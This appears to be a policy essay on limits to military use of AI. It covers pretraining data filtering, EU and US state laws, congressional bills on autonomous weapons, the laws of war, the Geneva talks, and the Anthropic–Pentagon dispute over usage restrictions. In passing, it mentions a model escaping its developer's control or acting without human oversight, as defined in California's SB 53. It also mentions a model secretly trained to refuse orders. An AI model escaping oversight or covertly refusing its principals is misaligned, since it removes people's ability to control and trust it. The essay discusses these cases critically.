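*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* extends data filtering to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving out either all viral proteins and their close relatives or only proteins from viruses that infect humans. In models with at least 35 million parameters, removing viral proteins worsened predictions of those proteins without affecting predictions of others. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because larger models are generally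 more capable. But a model's ability to predict protein sequences is only a rough measure of its ability to help someone design a virus.

Filtering training data suits biology because a developer can remove much of the dangerous knowledge and still have a useful model. It would do little against autonomous weapons. A vision model needs training images of lorries to count traffic or steer a delivery drone, so its developer has to keep them. Removing only images of tanks would not help much either, because an army has plenty of its own and could train the model on them with far less computing power than the original training required.

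## Outside law and the question of who should decide

AI companies write their usage policies, contracts and licences themselves or negotiate them with customers. Legislatures have begun to regulate the developers of the most capable models, but those laws mostly leave military weapons to governments, which have written few binding rules for themselves. Anthropic and the Pentagon were therefore arguing over limits that no legislature had set.

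### Laws on developers

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice the EU published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

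Under that chapter, developers must analyse four dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks to public safety and fundamental rights. The code leaves developers to judge whether armed drones pose such a risk.

The Act does not apply to AI systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As a result, a European laboratory that refuses a military use has only its contract to rely on, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells image-recognition software to both city traffic departments and an army must still follow the Act for the civilian product. The Act does not cover a separate version that the army orders for its missiles.

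California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks but does not require an outside audit.

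SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaping its developer's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder if a person did it. A model that directed a terrorist drone swarm could meet the last description, but one that only helped the terrorists write the swarm's software probably would not, because the law counts expert help only for CBRN weapons. SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it does not cover a Pentagon drone swarm.

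New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended the act to follow California's law closely, but the act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The Trump administration opposes both laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

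### Bills in Congress

No American law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, as Warren pointed out in her July letter to Hegseth. Members of Congress introduced several bills on the subject in 2026, and none has become law:

- Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March, would restrict lethal autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons.
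- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, from June, covers the same three areas and would require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions", according to MeriTalk.
- The Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June, would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", as Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported.
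- The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, from July, would have a person make the final decision whenever the military uses lethal force. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) names its sponsors as two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Tom Barrett.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill is less strict than her office's description of it. In *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, her office (2026) said the bill would ban autonomous weapons from killing "without human authorization". The text of the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) bans lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". This adds supervision to the vague standard in Directive 3000.09, and the bill does not define the standard. But the bill ties other uses of AI in autonomous weapons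 to the version of the directive "dated January 25, 2023", so the Pentagon could not loosen those requirements by rewriting its policy. OpenAI's critics could not find this protection in the company's weapons clause.

The defense secretary could waive the ban on a particular weapon for a year at a time, with no limit on renewals. To do so, the secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver, and that the weapon departs from its commander's intent no more often than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. Congress would receive the certification, with test results, within five days of the waiver.

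This would require the test data that neither side produced in the Anthropic dispute. If human crews make a mistake in 2% of attacks, testers would need about 150 realistic trials without a single error to be 95% confident that the weapon does no worse. They would need more trials if any went wrong, and probably a new set after a major change to the software or the targets. Even at the same error rate, a swarm that makes ten times as many attacks as a human crew would make ten times as many mistakes and could do more harm. The test also measures whether the weapon obeys its commander, so a weapon that carried out an unlawful order would pass.

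The American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracking page *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for Slotkin's bill and no action after its introduction. The Coons-Reed bill got further. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee, with the support of its Republicans, put much of it into its draft of the annual defence policy act. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, that the weapons keep records of how they selected targets, and that the Pentagon log failures and near misses.

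The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version mainly told the Pentagon to update its own policy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The Senate draft's rules will become law only if that text keeps them, both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Some of its other sections promote autonomy. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned ships and standards for autonomous defences against small drones.

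The Pentagon says it already observes the limits in Slotkin's bill. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to The Independent. If so, a statute would change little for the military now, but it would also bind later defense secretaries. These bills would still allow the armed forces to use AI. González, a critic of military AI quoted by Responsible Statecraft, calls it "misleading" to say that they would prohibit its use.

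### The laws of war

International humanitarian law, which includes the Geneva Conventions, already applies to states that use autonomous weapons. It requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross explains how it applies these rules to weapons that select their own targets.

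A commander launches such a weapon without knowing exactly what it will hit or when. The ICRC concludes that the commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. An officer who sends drones to attack air-defence radars in an empty valley for an hour may be able to meet this requirement, because a radar is a military target by its nature and nobody else is there. The officer probably could not meet it when sending drones to attack lorries carrying ammunition through a town, because the lorries are targets only while they carry it, and a driver may unload and pick up passengers before a drone arrives.

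Most armies have so far kept to the easier cases. The ICRC finds that they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with an operator who can intervene. It worries that they are relaxing these limits, and wants a treaty that would:

- ban weapons whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain;
- ban weapons designed or used to target people directly;
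- restrict all others by type of target, area, duration and scale, and confine them to places without civilians;
- require human supervision and a means of switching the weapon off.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would probably rule out giving today's large language models control over targeting, since even their developers cannot fully explain the models' answers. But the ICRC's analysis excludes software that helps people choose targets, which is how the American military has reportedly used Claude. The ordinary rules of attack still apply to the officer who approves strikes on those targets. In *Expert Comment*, an analysis for the University of Oxford, Brianna Rosen argues that neither law nor policy has properly addressed the danger such software poses to civilians.

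### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks at the United Nations in Geneva, governments agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028 but left open whether the rules would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed to start negotiating limits, and Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin in 2026. The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

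The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called it a "watered-down mandate". The delay matters because cheap weapons spread quickly. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some autonomous weapons.

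The new limits that the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons will have to wait, but the existing laws of war still apply. NPR therefore went too far when it wrote that the weapons will remain "unregulated" for at least two more years.

Countries that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s after talks under the same convention produced only partial restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too. A treaty binds governments, but it can require them to restrict companies too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to make it a crime for private citizens and businesses to do what it bans. A similar clause could stop a developer in a member country from supplying a banned weapon, even if the developer's usage policy allowed it.

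### The case against company limits

The Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic has four premises:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how a democracy uses force, because voters, legislators and courts can hold them to account.
2. Company executives do not answer to the public in this way.
3. The law already contains the limits that the public has chosen.
4. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision away from those officials.

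If all four are true, a company should not restrict what a lawful government does with its product.

Few people in this dispute reject democratic control of the armed forces, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But voters and legislators need information to hold anyone to account, and Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about its classified AI agreements. People in other countries, who may be the targets of strikes or surveillance, have no vote. These are reasons to strengthen public oversight, but they do not show that a technology executive would judge better than a poorly supervised official.

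The premise about executives is largely correct. Employees, customers and investors can put pressure on a company, but none of them represents the public. Google's withdrawal of its weapons pledge showed how easily a company can abandon a limit that other people value. Anthropic's next management could likewise decide that fully autonomous weapons are acceptable, and voters would have no say.

The claim that the law already contains the public's limits is much weaker. Congress has required the Pentagon to report on its autonomous weapons and on changes to its directive, but no statute sets specific limits on how the military uses such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive on its own. Slotkin said that Congress was "behind" in setting limits. A defender of the Pentagon could argue that Congress also made a democratic choice by not banning these weapons, but that argument would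 be more convincing if Congress had debated a ban and voted it down.

The two sides disagree about what is lawful. Parnell stated that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, while Amodei refused the phrase "all lawful uses" because he thought the law allowed some such surveillance. They may have had different activities in mind, since an agency can buy location data about millions of people without spying on any of them in the traditional sense. A contract that permits every lawful use leaves such disagreements to the customer's lawyers.

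Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wants to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". According to Constantin, he suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms. But in a free market a supplier may decline to sell on those terms, as Anthropic did.

A company's limits take decisions away from officials when they are hidden or imposed suddenly, but not when both sides have agreed to them. Rosen notes that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the company's contract in July 2025. If officials later changed their minds, they could end the contract or invite new bids. They would have no such choice if a developer secretly trained a model to refuse certain orders, or switched one off during a battle.

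### The case for a maker's right to refuse

A defence of Anthropic can begin with the idea that people who make a product share some responsibility for harm they could foresee when they sold it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, reflect this view. They are not binding law, but they call on companies to respect human rights even where governments fail to.

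A supplier can share responsibility for harm done with its model, and its share depends on how closely its work contributes to that harm. A company whose model picks targets is more responsible than one whose model writes an army's payroll letters. One objection is that the user is to blame. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that "the commander remains accountable", because nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. But Hinds was explaining why an army cannot blame its software, and her point does not rule out that the supplier is also responsible.

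The defence also relies on the developer's knowledge of its model. Anthropic trained Claude and has seen it fail in ways a buyer might not discover, which is a good reason to listen when the company says a use is unsafe. However, the armed forces know more about combat and can run their own tests. An objection on safety grounds should also lapse once a weapon performs well enough.

Technical knowledge gives much less support to a refusal on moral grounds. Amodei has no special expertise in whether a government should compile files on its citizens. A developer that refuses such work is acting on conscience, like a printer who turns down a pamphlet. Its leaders have consciences and decide what it sells, though some people doubt that a company with thousands of employees and shareholders has a conscience of its own.

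Another premise is that nobody has a general duty to sell. Even Joel Thayer, who thinks the courts were too kind to Anthropic, accepts that a company may decline government business. That right has limits, such as those in the Defense Production Act. A democracy fighting for survival would have a strong claim on a product it could not get elsewhere.

The last premise is that the government can still carry out its policy without the company's help. A refusal is easiest to justify when other suppliers can do the work, because it then affects only what the company itself does. When the company is the only supplier, refusing also limits what the country can do. Anthropic was close to being the only supplier in early 2026, but by May the Pentagon had eight agreements with other firms.

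The two arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. Thayer, Amodei and both courts that heard the case agree that the Pentagon may buy from someone else, and hardly anyone thinks that Anthropic had to sell on any terms. The disagreement is over whether a company may supply a product while restricting its use. The argument against company limits justifies banning hidden controls and guaranteeing that the service will not stop during an operation, while the argument for refusal justifies open conditions, agreed beforehand, that the government is free to reject.

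Rosen warns that punishing a company for proposing such conditions could discourage others from working with the armed forces.

### Critics of both sides

Some critics trust neither the companies nor the military to set the limits. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has objected to developers assessing the risks of their own products and wants independent assessors. *Mind the Gap*, her 2024 paper with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, concluded that military systems may need to be entirely separate from commercial AI models. It argued that commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems, and that the personal data they were trained on could help someone choose targets.

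Separation would remove the question of whether a chatbot company should restrict an army, because the army would not use the company's product. But the Pentagon would have to build its own models at great expense, and they would probably be worse. It could still use them without any outside limit, so Khlaaf's demand for independent assessment would remain important.

In 2026, Amnesty International asked OpenAI about its human rights policies for military uses of generative AI. In letters of 15 April and 12 May, OpenAI (2026) replied that the relevant question was how to reduce the harm from armed forces using AI in conflict, not whether they would use it. It argued that democratic governments needed to understand the technology, and that AI with proper safeguards could help them protect people and deter aggression.

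That is a reason for OpenAI to work with democratic governments, but it does not determine which work OpenAI should accept. Even if wars will involve AI anyway, a company can decline to help with the most dangerous uses.

The May letter also describes OpenAI's limits more firmly than its contract does. In it, OpenAI tells Amnesty that its agreement with the Pentagon includes a red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause forbids the system only from directing them "independently", and only where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI says that if it finds a violation, it will "work with the Department to remediate". The letter does not mention ending the contract, although OpenAI has said elsewhere that it could.

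A further human rights objection applies to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon. Their public argument about surveillance concerned Americans, and Rosen observes that neither company's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. A complete ban would be unrealistic because intelligence agencies exist partly to watch foreigners, but privacy is a human right regardless of citizenship, and a limit that applies only to Americans does not protect anyone else.

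The ICRC's objection to autonomous weapons also differs from Anthropic's. Anthropic says current models are not reliable enough, and the Coons-Reed bill would likewise require some human control only until AI becomes reliable. Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". On that view, an autonomous drone that made fewer mistakes than a human crew would still be unacceptable if it targeted people. That position is hard to defend to civilians whom the more accurate drone would have spared. But accuracy tests don't measure how many more attacks a government might order once it no longer needs soldiers to carry them out.

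### Four remedies

Critics and legislators have proposed remedies that address different gaps.

| Remedy | Gap it would close | What it would leave open | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The Pentagon sets and can loosen its own limits | Whether anyone obeys the law in secret | Several bills; a negotiated defence act awaiting passage |
| Published contracts | The public cannot see which limits apply | Whether those limits are adequate | OpenAI has published some clauses |
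| Outside audits | No independent body checks reliability or compliance | What the limits should be | Independent assessors at OpenAI; testing rules in the Senate's draft |
| Procurement rules | Each company bargains alone, and a looser rival can replace it | Weapons built without commercial suppliers | The 2026 defence act requires guidelines for buying AI models |

A statute is the best answer to the problem of legitimacy, because elected representatives would set the limit and a company would no longer need to. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to do this through the annual defence act. If the law only repeated "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard would be harder to repeal but no clearer. Requiring a person to approve every target would be clear, but it could prevent a ship from defending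 itself against a dozen missiles at once. Congress could treat defensive weapons separately, as the Pentagon's directive already does by exempting some of them from senior review.

Publishing contracts would be quicker, since the Pentagon and the companies could do it without a new law. Outsiders could then check a claim like the one OpenAI made to Amnesty, and legislators could compare what each company had accepted, though publication would not improve a weak clause. If a clause would reveal a secret system, the Pentagon could show it to the congressional defence committees in private.

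Audits would address the risk that a good rule may have no effect on a classified network that outsiders cannot see. The auditors would need security clearances, access to the records of real operations, and a budget that the officials they are checking do not control. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, already audits secret programmes. The assessors now working inside OpenAI can test its models, but they cannot learn from those tests what an officer did with an answer. Auditors could examine the records of target selection that the Senate draft would require. One of the bills that MeriTalk describes would also protect personnel who report misuse of AI, including through anonymous channels.

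Procurement rules could stop the Pentagon from playing suppliers off against each other. If every contract had to include the same minimum limits, a company would gain nothing by offering looser ones. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones, according to LawAI, a research institute. But in January 2026 the Pentagon told its officials to put "any lawful use" into all contracts within 180 days. That rule is also uniform, but it removes the companies' limits without replacing them. A later administration could reverse such a policy just as quickly, whereas minimum terms would be harder to undo if Congress wrote them into law.

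None of the four would restrain the Russian or Chinese armed forces, or anyone who builds a weapon from a downloaded model. A treaty with criminal penalties could apply to some of them, but only in countries that join and enforce it.
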